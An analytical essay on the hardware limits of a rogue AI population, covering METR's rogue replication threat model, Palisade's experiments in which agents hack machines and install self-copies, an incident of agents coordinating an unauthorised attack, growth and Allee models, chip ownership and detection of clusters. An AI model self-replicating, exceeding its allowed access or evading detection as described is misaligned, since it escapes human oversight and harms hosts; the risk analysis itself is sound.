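One accelerator uses about as much power as an electric heater. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes, so 1,000 accelerators would draw about as much power as 1,500 homes, and 100,000 about as much as 150,000. Newer chips do more computing with the same power. The largest known site has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and the biggest sites draw nearly a gigawatt, or about 0.7 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing.

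Electricity is a small part of the cost of a rented chip. An accelerator that runs all year uses about $1,300 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting it for the year costs $17,500 at $2 an hour, the rental price that Erdil assumes.

### Hours of work

Converting tokens into human labour involves much more guesswork. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses two methods. The first starts from the speed at which people think, around 380 words a minute, which makes about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second starts from GPT-5's use of between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person about an hour, which makes a working day equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million tokens. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* treats this ratio as the main unknown in forecasting electricity demand, and suggests watching whether it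 stays between the low millions and the low tens of millions.

At 150 tokens a second, a chip produces 13 million tokens in 24 hours, which the second method equates to between 1.6 and 16 human working days. With requests of 25,000 tokens, which Epoch considers typical of coding agents, the range is twelve times higher, at 19 to 190 working days. In *Compute as People*, a personal blog post, Milkweed estimates that an hour of expert labour takes half an hour of H100 time, or six working days per chip per day. Epoch's central estimate for OpenAI was 7 million workers on hardware equal to about 480,000 H100s. That is about 15 workers per H100, but the 90 per cent interval runs from fewer than one to more than 600.

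All these figures cover only tasks that the models can already do, which in practice means work at a computer. They also assume that the chip is busy around the clock, and they leave out failed attempts. The calculation per chip also assumes that a token from Kimi K2.6 is as useful as one from GPT-5, which is reasonable because Epoch rates the two models about equally capable. The evidence allows only a rough estimate of a few human workers per accelerator, and possibly many more.

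### The same unit on the human side

A recruit's whole body uses about 100 watts at rest, and the brain needs no accelerator. Recruits can eat and sleep at home with their families, pass for ordinary villagers, and carry a rifle over a hill. The insurgency pays for little of this.

Unlike an insurgent recruit, a session needs no training, and when it ends, the accelerator can run another. An accelerator also can't inform or desert, but a session can refuse instructions. When the experimenters told the 122-billion-parameter model to hack a server and copy itself there, it refused in 77 of 124 runs. A model that had started copying itself unprompted would presumably refuse less often.

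Losses also affect an insurgent band and a running copy of an AI differently. A band of ten that loses one fighter still has nine. GLM-5.2 at 4 bits fits on five 80 GB accelerators but not on four, so a copy running on five stops when it loses one, unless it can move part of the weights to much slower memory.

### How the requirement is changing

The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is falling fast. Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with those that fit on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500. The small models matched what the best had achieved 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from July 2025, scored 74 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. The lag in real use may be longer, because developers of small models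 are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The comparison ends in August 2025.

More recent figures cover open-weight models of all sizes. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, though more capable closed models already existed by then. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a gaming card, so a rogue AI confined to such cards would be further behind than these figures suggest.

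Prices show the same trend. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Better chips account for only part of this, since chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year. The rest must come from other sources, such as smaller models, more efficient software and lower profit margins. The estimate is based partly on the cost of answering one multiple-choice question, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. That may be a poor guide to the cost of a week's work by an agent.

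Longer reasoning increases the compute a copy needs, because each task takes more chip time and its growing text leaves room for fewer sessions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 could do the same with 5 million, although the cost fell only about threefold because each token was more expensive. New abilities tend to be expensive when they first appear and get cheaper within a year or so.

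Accelerators also vary too much in performance to serve as a stable unit. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic. On that index, one Nvidia GB300 can do as much agent work as eight of the slightly older H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report. But in a test with a real model, the GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted. The world's total capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. How many agents it could support depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models.

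### Why training takes so much more

Running a model uses about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Training uses about six, because after each prediction the system also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. The bigger difference is the number of tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model with 32 billion active parameters, as many as Kimi K2.6, on 15 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this class. The arithmetic comes to

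6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations.

The same effort would produce 45 trillion tokens of output. At 8 million tokens per human working day, that is over 5 million days of work.

Eight H100s have enough memory to run Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits, but not to train a model of that size. Common training methods store about 16 bytes for each parameter, or 16 TB for a trillion parameters. Even with enough memory, eight H100s would need 28 years to train such a model if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed at 2-byte precision. A thousand H100s at that speed could finish in under three months, not counting failed runs or the work of collecting data. A rogue AI with a few servers therefore could not train such a model, but one that controlled a large cluster for about three months might. Catching up with the leading developers would be harder,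 since the computing power used to train their models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

A rogue AI that can't train a successor keeps roughly the abilities it escaped with. It can write itself better tools, keep notes, spend longer on each problem and perhaps make small adjustments to its weights, which takes far less hardware than training from scratch. Meanwhile, the best models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was about 8 points. The falling cost of a given ability helps a rogue AI less than it might seem, because much of the saving comes from new models, while its own weights stay the same size. It could download and run a newer open-weight model, but that model might not pursue the same goals.

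## How a rogue AI could obtain hardware, and how fast it could then grow

A rogue AI that can't train a successor can still run more copies of itself if it finds machines for them. It could rent or buy machines, break into other people's, misuse its developer's, or find people willing to host it.

Renting is the quickest of these. A cloud company can start a server for a new customer within minutes, so the limits are money and the company's identity checks, which vary a lot. At least one customer has reported showing no identification to rent three servers with eight H100s each, which could run three copies of Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits per parameter. But a provider that becomes suspicious can end the rental at once.

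No cloud company can switch off accelerators that the AI has bought, but the AI would have to pay people to receive, install and repair them, or pay a data centre to house the servers. Anyone involved could go to the police, so an AI that buys hardware would have some of the problems that an insurgency has with recruits.

A rogue AI could avoid renting hardware by breaking into other people's machines. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites the precedent of cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. A capable model is harder to run on hacked machines than mining software is, because few servers that an attacker can reach over the internet have suitable accelerators.

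An agent inside an AI company already runs on a huge stock of hardware and doesn't need to move its weights, but it depends on the company not noticing or not stopping it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test set up an unauthorised message board on the company's own infrastructure and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Crawley and Tanaka treat this as a form of recruitment, because the agents that joined were already running. A group that grows this way gains members but no hardware, and the company keeps paying for the machines.

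Finally, people might host a rogue AI because it pays or persuades them, or because they like the idea. The AI would then need recruits, as an insurgency does, but it would need much less from each of them. A host gives up some electricity and the use of a graphics card, and can stop at any time.

### Agents that own no hardware

An agent built on a commercial model can be very small. Its instructions, personality and notes are a few text files, which total about 50 kB for agents on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework that is free to download. These files take a fraction of a second to upload over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, while a terabyte of model weights takes more than nine days.

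To copy itself, such an agent needs an ordinary server, which some companies offer for free, and an account with a model provider. It doesn't need its own accelerator, so the world's stock of chips hardly limits it, but it has to pay for every token.

The provider can stop all the copies that use its model if it can identify and close their accounts. But an agent could switch providers, use stolen access keys or move to an open-weight model served by a smaller company. Until recently, only the best commercial models could keep an agent working for long. That gave a few providers a great deal of control, which better open-weight models now weaken.

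This kind of agent is more like a computer virus than like the escaped systems described in most writing on loss of control. The model it relies on stays with the provider, who can change the model's safeguards or withdraw it.

### METR's threat model and the argument about it

The usual definition of a self-sustaining rogue AI comes from METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which calls this capability autonomous replication and adaptation. Under this definition, a system must be able to make money and turn money or other resources into more computing power. It does not need to be able to steal its own weights, because a human might leak them.

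METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) expanded this into a scenario. A capable model runs outside anyone's control after someone steals, leaks or publishes its weights, or after it copies them out itself. Its copies earn money, buy more compute and hide from the authorities, until there are enough of them to do serious damage.

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth. Its main revenue example was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to trick a company into sending them money. METR estimated that rogue AIs with 5 per cent of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It considered a population on the scale of 10,000 H100s, which would cost $175 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each. The fraud could cover that, but METR simply assumed the 5 per cent share, and human criminals with their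 own AI tools would compete for the same victims.

Ten thousand H100s is less than 1 per cent of the capacity of the largest known data centre. There are easily enough chips in the world for such a population, so the question is whether it could obtain and keep them.

AI safety researchers, including those at METR who wrote about the threat, have disagreed about how much it matters. Sceptics argue that a rogue AI would have to live on the fringes of society, hiding from people who want to shut it down, and would fall behind AI companies that have far more compute. Crime is hard to stop, they say, but it is much easier to stop a rogue AI from paying for large amounts of compute, and the more work the AI's copies do, the more likely someone is to notice them. These sceptics worry more about a model that stays inside an important institution and subverts it than about one that escapes.

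Defenders of the threat model reply that many accelerators in data centres and gaming computers are untracked, and that some sellers do little to check their buyers. A rogue AI could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that finding one would not reveal the others. The most careful defenders claim only that roughly human-level rogue AIs might be hard to eliminate completely. They do not claim that such AIs could obtain 5 per cent of the world's accelerators, and they accept that governments could shut them out of most of the supply.

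So the two sides largely agree on hardware but disagree about whether a rogue AI with a small share of it would matter. It might if governments slowed down AI development, because the rogue AI would ignore the slowdown and could begin to catch up. Sceptics answer that governments able to agree on a slowdown could also agree to restrict the sale of chips to rogue AIs. That may be too optimistic, because AI companies have known addresses and employees, whereas a government would have to find a rogue AI before it could stop it from buying chips.

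Most computers on the internet have no accelerator able to run a large model, so even a very good hacker would find usable hardware in only a minority of them. This is a reason to doubt the view, held by a few people, that rogue AIs will get more compute than the leading companies because they could steal it while the companies stay within the law.

Since 2024, AI companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies, while models have become better at the skills it requires. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* traces the change in policy. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards; a 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version drops it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. Between 2023 and 2025, models'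 success rate in the British government's tests of replication skills rose from 5 to 60 per cent, though no model spontaneously attempted to replicate in those tests.

### Three hops in under three hours

The most direct evidence on how fast a population could grow comes from Palisade Research, the laboratory that published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* in May 2026. Its researchers told an AI agent to break into another machine, install a model there and get it running. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The main results, leaving out runs in which the agent refused, were:

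| Agent | Accelerators used by the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 2 H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 1 A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 1 A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's own | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The samples are too small to show that the 27-billion-parameter model is better at this than the larger one. The progress of Anthropic's models is much clearer. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, got into every machine it attacked but produced a working copy in only 6 of 37 runs, mostly because it couldn't finish the installation. Opus 4.6, released three months later, produced a working copy in 29 of 36.

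GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 have no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. Their results show that they can set up a model on somebody else's machine, not that they could copy themselves.

In a separate experiment, Palisade placed four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one instruction to the 27-billion-parameter model on the first machine. The model installed a copy of itself on the second machine, that copy did the same on the third, and the third machine's copy did the same on the fourth. The three transfers took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, without human help. The last copy was working and could have continued to spread, but the researchers stopped the experiment there.

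The test machines were much easier targets than most real ones. The researchers had planted a weakness in each machine and added no further defences. Each machine also had a suitable accelerator, and the agent did not have to find its target. Palisade thinks that finding vulnerable machines with suitable accelerators on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to real self-replication.

Reliability is also lower than the successful chain suggests. In a more controlled test, the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts at the first hop, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If the hops are independent and each copy gets one attempt, all three succeed about once in a thousand tries. A real agent could try again, but every failed attempt would give defenders a chance to notice it.

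### From one copy to 10,000

Three hops in 161 minutes is an average of 54 minutes each. In the experiment, each copy installed only one more. Suppose instead that every copy keeps installing new ones, one at a time, and never fails. The population then doubles every 54 minutes:

N(t) = 2^(t/54),

where t is the time in minutes. It takes 13.3 doublings to get from one copy to 10,000, or about 12 hours. If only a third of the attempts succeed, it takes about 29 hours.

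Palisade's public simulator does a similar calculation, using the success rates and times Palisade measured. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours in the simulation. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers describe the result as an upper limit, not a realistic forecast.

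The figure is also doubtful because it assumes that every copy succeeds as often as the original. At a success rate of 81 per cent, the population grows 1.81-fold in each 45-minute round of attempts and reaches 13,000 copies after about 16 rounds. But in the experiment, the copies that Opus installed were Qwen models, which succeeded only 19 per cent of the time. If the original succeeded at Opus's rate and all its copies at Qwen's, 16 rounds would produce about 65 copies.

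Growth could also be faster than one copy at a time, because a single copy can run many sessions and attack several machines at once. Network speed matters too. Qwen3.5's files total about 119 GB and take 16 minutes to send at a gigabit per second, or more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed.

However fast it starts, the population slows down as the usable machines fill up. The simplest description of this is the logistic equation:

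dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K).

N is the number of copies, r is the growth rate when machines are plentiful, and K is the carrying capacity of the available hardware. The term in brackets is the share of places still free. When N is small, it is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When N reaches K, growth stops. Starting from one copy, with r set so that the population at first doubles every 54 minutes:

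| Carrying capacity | Time until half full |
|---|---|
| 1,000 copies | 9 hours |
| 10,000 copies | 12 hours |
| 100,000 copies | 15 hours |

Each tenfold increase in capacity adds only three hours. A defender who removes 90% of the vulnerable machines in advance therefore gains little time, but cuts the final population by 90%.

Once a rogue AI's copies fill the machines available to it, their population can grow only as fast as more machines become available. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every five and a half months. If the hardware open to a rogue AI grew at the same rate, its population would take more than 4,000 times as long to double as it did at the start. Islamic State at most doubled or tripled within months in 2014, so at this stage a rogue AI would grow about as fast as a very successful insurgency.

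A population of AI copies running on hijacked machines could also reach its limit, K, while most of the world's accelerators remain inaccessible to it, because K includes only the machines it can break into and run on. To grow further, it would have to break into better-defended machines or start renting.

### Earning the rent

A rented copy has to earn more than it costs. Let e be what a copy earns in a day, c its rent and other running costs, and F the money needed to start another copy. If the AI spends its whole surplus on new copies, then

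growth per day = (e − c) ÷ F.

Renting one A100, which is enough to run the 27-billion-parameter model, costs $1 to $2 an hour, according to Palisade. At $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, a copy that earns $45 a day has $9 left over. If the provider wants one day's rent in advance, the upfront cost F is $36, and the population grows by 25 per cent a day and doubles in about three days. If the provider wants a month's rent in advance, F is $1,080 and doubling takes nearly twelve weeks. If each copy earns only $35 a day, the population can't cover its rent and has to shrink.

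Shutdowns by providers slow the growth in the number of copies, just as deaths and desertions slow the growth of an insurgency. If the AI must pay a month's rent in advance, the population grows by 0.8 per cent a day, so it would shrink if providers found and closed 1 per cent of the rentals each day. If the AI pays daily, the same rate of closures would barely slow its growth. A rule requiring rent in advance could therefore limit a rented population as much as a large increase in detection.

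A rogue AI may find it hard to profit from honest work. Anyone can rent the same accelerator, run the same open-weight model and sell the same service, so competition pushes the price of the work down towards the cost of the compute. The rogue AI also has the costs of hiding, and many customers won't deal with a supplier that has no legal identity. It would do better if its model were more capable than any its competitors can rent, or if it turned to crime.

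A population of rogue AI copies may get better at earning money over time. Grey and Segerie argue that once copies differ, those that make money more efficiently or avoid detection better will replace the others. The copies would first have to change, for example by rewriting their instructions, because identical copies would all be equally good at earning money.

### The smallest population that can grow

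In the calculations so far, a single copy can start a population. Crawley and Tanaka argue that this may be wrong if agents are better at acquiring hardware when they work together. A small group might then die out under the same conditions in which a large one grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who showed in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in poisoned water when grouped than when alone.

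Their model first treats agents that work alone. Each makes one attempt to gain hardware in a period of length τ. With probability q the attempt succeeds and adds κ new agents on average, while a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost in the same period. This gives

τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ).

A population of agents of any size grows if each agent's success rate per period (q) is greater than μ/κ, where μ is the share of the population that disappears in each period and κ is the number of agents each success adds. For example, if a fifth of the population disappears in each period and each success adds two agents, the success rate must be above 10 per cent.

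If instead all the agents work on one shared attempt, the chance of success depends on how many there are. Crawley and Tanaka replace q with

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of size N₀ that somebody has tested, and β measures how much extra agents help. They derive this from a picture of the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, in which each further level costs many times more work. The population grows once p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which happens above a critical size:

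N_crit = N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β).

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10 per cent. Growth requires 20 per cent, so the 16 agents would die out. With β = 0.035, a population above about 463 would grow without any agent becoming more capable. Testing small groups could therefore give false reassurance.

The threshold of 463 agents depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for this task. It would fall to about 86 if β were twice as large and rise to about 13,400 if β were half as large. The threshold is also very sensitive to losses. If defenders removed a quarter more agents per period, growth would require a success rate of 25 per cent and the threshold would rise to about 2,900.

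Some evidence suggests that larger groups of agents do better. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which up to 1,024 agents worked on reproducing software, and success rose roughly with the logarithm of their number. OpenAI's published data on groups of agents in cybersecurity stop at 16, although the company has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near the threshold. They assume that an agent's risk of discovery stays the same as the population grows, but a larger group may well attract more attention.

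Most importantly for a limit set by hardware, the model assumes that compute never runs short. Crawley and Tanaka point out that κ should depend on N where it does. The simplest change is to multiply κ by 1 − N/K, the share of free places from the logistic equation, so that a successful attempt adds fewer agents as machines become scarce:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × (1 − N/K) × p(N) − μ).

With the example's numbers, no population can grow unless K is at least about 10,300. With only 1,000 usable machines, even a group of 500 agents, which is above the original threshold, would die out. Scarce hardware could therefore prevent growth from starting, as well as stop it later. If agents do not need each other's help, however, a single capable copy with a few free machines is enough to start growth.

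### Skill first, hardware later

No rogue AI population as large as the one in METR's scenario is known to exist, although thousands of accelerators can be rented every day. Unless such a population has stayed hidden, something other than a hardware shortage must be preventing one from forming. Models may rarely try to replicate, and those that try may lack the skill.

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested individual skills that a rogue AI would need. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 20 groups of tasks, which cover obtaining model weights, installing them on new machines, getting money or compute, and keeping access to the machines. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that was true of 9 groups.

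The models were good at renting compute. They could navigate providers' websites, choose servers of the right size and pay in cryptocurrency. But they failed completely at a simple identity check that required a photograph of an invented person and a matching identity card. Some tried to draw the card with basic graphics code. UK AISI expected newer image generators to make this check much easier, so models may now be able to pass it. The models also had trouble setting up agents that would keep running. Some models noticed that the tests were simulations and refused to continue, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

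A rogue AI would also have to carry out work that lasts weeks. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that AI systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate that autonomous replication requires completing tasks that take a person weeks. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks of at least 16 hours. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, that length would grow from 16 hours to two 40-hour weeks in about nine months. But a system that fails half the time at a task it must complete to survive would not last long, so the necessary level could be higher.

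*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports growing evidence that AI systems can earn or seize money and compute, but still considers their abilities insufficient for a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls such a loss "weakly plausible" on present evidence, much of which comes from artificial settings. It warns that this finding implies little about more capable systems. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, O'Reilly, an outside expert, says that malware has copied itself for decades, but he knows of no case in the wild involving a locally run language model.

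In Palisade's experiment, researchers supplied the hardware and made the machines easy to enter. A model that fits on one accelerator then copied itself three times. This suggests that a lack of skill limits growth mainly because real machines are harder to find and enter, and that this limit will loosen as models improve.

The limit on a rogue AI's growth depends on how it gets hardware. One that hijacks machines will run out of vulnerable ones with suitable accelerators, possibly within a day. One that rents must first get past identity checks and then earn more than its rent, and it would face a physical shortage of chips only at a much larger size. An agent made of text files can run only as long as its provider allows it. Strictly speaking, hardware is the limiting factor only for a system that is already good at breaking in, earning money and staying hidden.

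## How concentrated and how visible each base is

A few companies own most of the hardware that a rogue AI would need. An insurgency's manpower isn't concentrated in this way, because each potential recruit decides separately whether to join. But a rogue AI could run on the hardware those companies don't own.

### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold accelerators with the combined capacity of about 20.2 million H100s, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, which uses Epoch AI's data. A chip's H100 equivalent is its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

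The stock has probably about doubled since then. Five leading designers shipped about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that quarterly sales of computing power were growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 26 per cent a quarter. At that rate, the first three quarters of 2026 would have added about 22 million H100 equivalents, bringing the total to 42 million.

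Electricity gives a second estimate. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks can supply 15.7 GW to their computing equipment. If they all have as many chips per megawatt as the five largest, about 1,100 H100 equivalents, they hold 17 million H100 equivalents in total. Epoch thinks they make up 46 per cent of the world's working capacity, so the world total would be about 37 million. This is close to the first estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence because the 46 per cent could be anything from 30 to 79 per cent.

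Ownership figures exist only up to the end of 2025. They come mainly from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026):

| Owner | Share | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 25% | 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 46% | 9.3 million |
| Chinese companies | just over 5% | 1.2 million |
| Everyone else | about 24% | 4.7 million |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each owner's share and adding up the results. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized owners that would be just as concentrated. If Google has 25 per cent and the next four companies have 11.5 per cent each, the number is

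1 / (0.25² + 4 × 0.115²) ≈ 8.7.

The true figure is lower, because the four companies differ in size and the remaining owners add a little to the sum. By the same measure, the Malayan guerrillas had 7,000 owners when they numbered 7,000, because each fighter owned their own labour and could withdraw it by leaving.

The five big companies are all American, so one government has authority over the owners of most of the chips, though some of these chips are in other countries. The companies' share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a rogue AI needs a certain number of chips rather than a share of the total, and the number outside the five companies still rose because the total stock grew so fast.

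Companies that own chips often rent them to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents used by the five leading AI developers in December 2025, or 30 per cent of the stock. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* also concludes that most AI compute probably goes to other uses. Some of it runs advertising and search, and much of it serves outside customers whose work the owner may know little about.

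Chip production is more concentrated still. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied about 65 per cent of the new computing power that Voronoi counts, and Google 22 per cent. Most designers don't make their own chips. Google, for example, orders its TPUs through Broadcom, which has them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that only a handful of suppliers make the memory and lithography machines involved. Barnett therefore expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold. But an accelerator typically lasts three to six years, so a rogue AI could run for a long time on chips that have already left the factory.

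### The largest sites

The five largest sites that Epoch tracks are all in the United States:

| Site | Chip owner | Power for computing | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

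Together they hold 4.9 million H100 equivalents, about an eighth of a world stock of 40 million. The power figures are capacities, and data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of capacity on average. Including cooling and other overheads, all 99 sites could draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first in early November, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

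Chinese sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a large one in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 MW. That is about an eighteenth of Colossus 2's computing capacity, with more than an eighth of its power.

Nobody can hide data centres of this size. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain after the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a drone that defenders had shot down. Either way, Iran knew where the data centres were, whereas guerrillas spend much of their effort keeping their opponents from finding them.

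### What lies outside them

Epoch's 99 sites leave out roughly half of the world's AI compute. Some of the rest is in large data centres that opened before 2024, which the survey mostly excludes, and some is in large sites that Epoch hasn't found. Barnett believes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. That could be true even if Epoch's survey covers only half of the total, but it doesn't establish how much compute is outside large data centres.

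A small remainder of the compute could still run a large number of AI copies. The figures in the table are based on the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and on the assumption that a chip's memory scales with its computing power. A 27-billion-parameter model runs on one H100, and Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits needs a server with eight H100s.

| Share of the stock | H100s | Copies of the small model | Copies of Kimi K2.6 |
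|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 200,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 250 |

The rogue AI population in METR's threat model would run on 10,000 H100s, or one chip in 2,000. Even if each chip did the computer work of only one person, the population would have more workers than the Malayan insurgency had fighters. Insurgencies can also survive with a small share of the population. Malaya's 7,000 guerrillas were about 0.14 per cent of its roughly 5 million people. Controlling nearly everyone, or nearly every chip, may therefore not be enough to stop an insurgency or a rogue AI.

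These figures are upper limits, since the chips have owners who are usually using them. Smuggling gives a better idea of how many chips can be hidden. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024, in breach of American export controls. The estimate is very uncertain, but it is ten times the number in METR's scenario. People bought those chips to use them, so a rogue AI would still have had to rent or steal time on them.

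Ordinary data centres could also house such clusters. The Modern War Institute counts more than ten thousand data centres worldwide and says a conventional one draws 20 MW or more. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 15 MW, at 1.5 kW per chip including cooling, so it could fit into one of them. Many older buildings can't cool the newest racks, which use over 100 kW each. But a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW, and an ordinary rack uses 5 to 15 kW, so an old data centre could put one server in each rack.

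None of these totals includes gaming cards, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data leaves out. Household computers with these cards could run smaller models.

### What gives a facility away

Epoch AI looks for data centres by starting with company announcements, news, permits and rumours, then searching for the sites in satellite images. In one example from its data centre *Methodology*, researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched Google Earth images of the area and found a large stretch of freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

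Warehouses can look much the same from above, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling also reveals the size of the facility, because nearly all the power that enters a chip leaves it as heat:

computing power ≈ capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. But Epoch expects only about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and it once put a Microsoft site at an impossible 1.5 GW because it mistook one type of cooler for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside,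 yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Other evidence can reveal smaller clusters. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider ten methods, among them remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. The smallest cluster that each kind of evidence could pick out can be roughly estimated from its power use:

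| Evidence | Rough lower limit | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's survey | 100 MW for computing when complete | 80,000 |
| Texas's special rules for large new electricity customers | 75 MW | 50,000 |
| Thermal images from orbit | several MW | a few thousand |
| Air-quality permit for one large diesel generator | 2 MW | 1,300 |
| Purchase records | one server | 8 |

The figure for heat is the least certain. Each pixel from a Landsat satellite's thermal camera covers a square about 100 metres on a side. At midday the sun delivers up to 10 MW to that area, while 1,000 H100s give off 1.5 MW, mostly as warm air, which the camera detects poorly. The cluster would be easier to spot at night, but so would other heat sources, such as bakeries and cold stores. Epoch uses thermal images from drones, mainly to check whether sites it already knows about are running.

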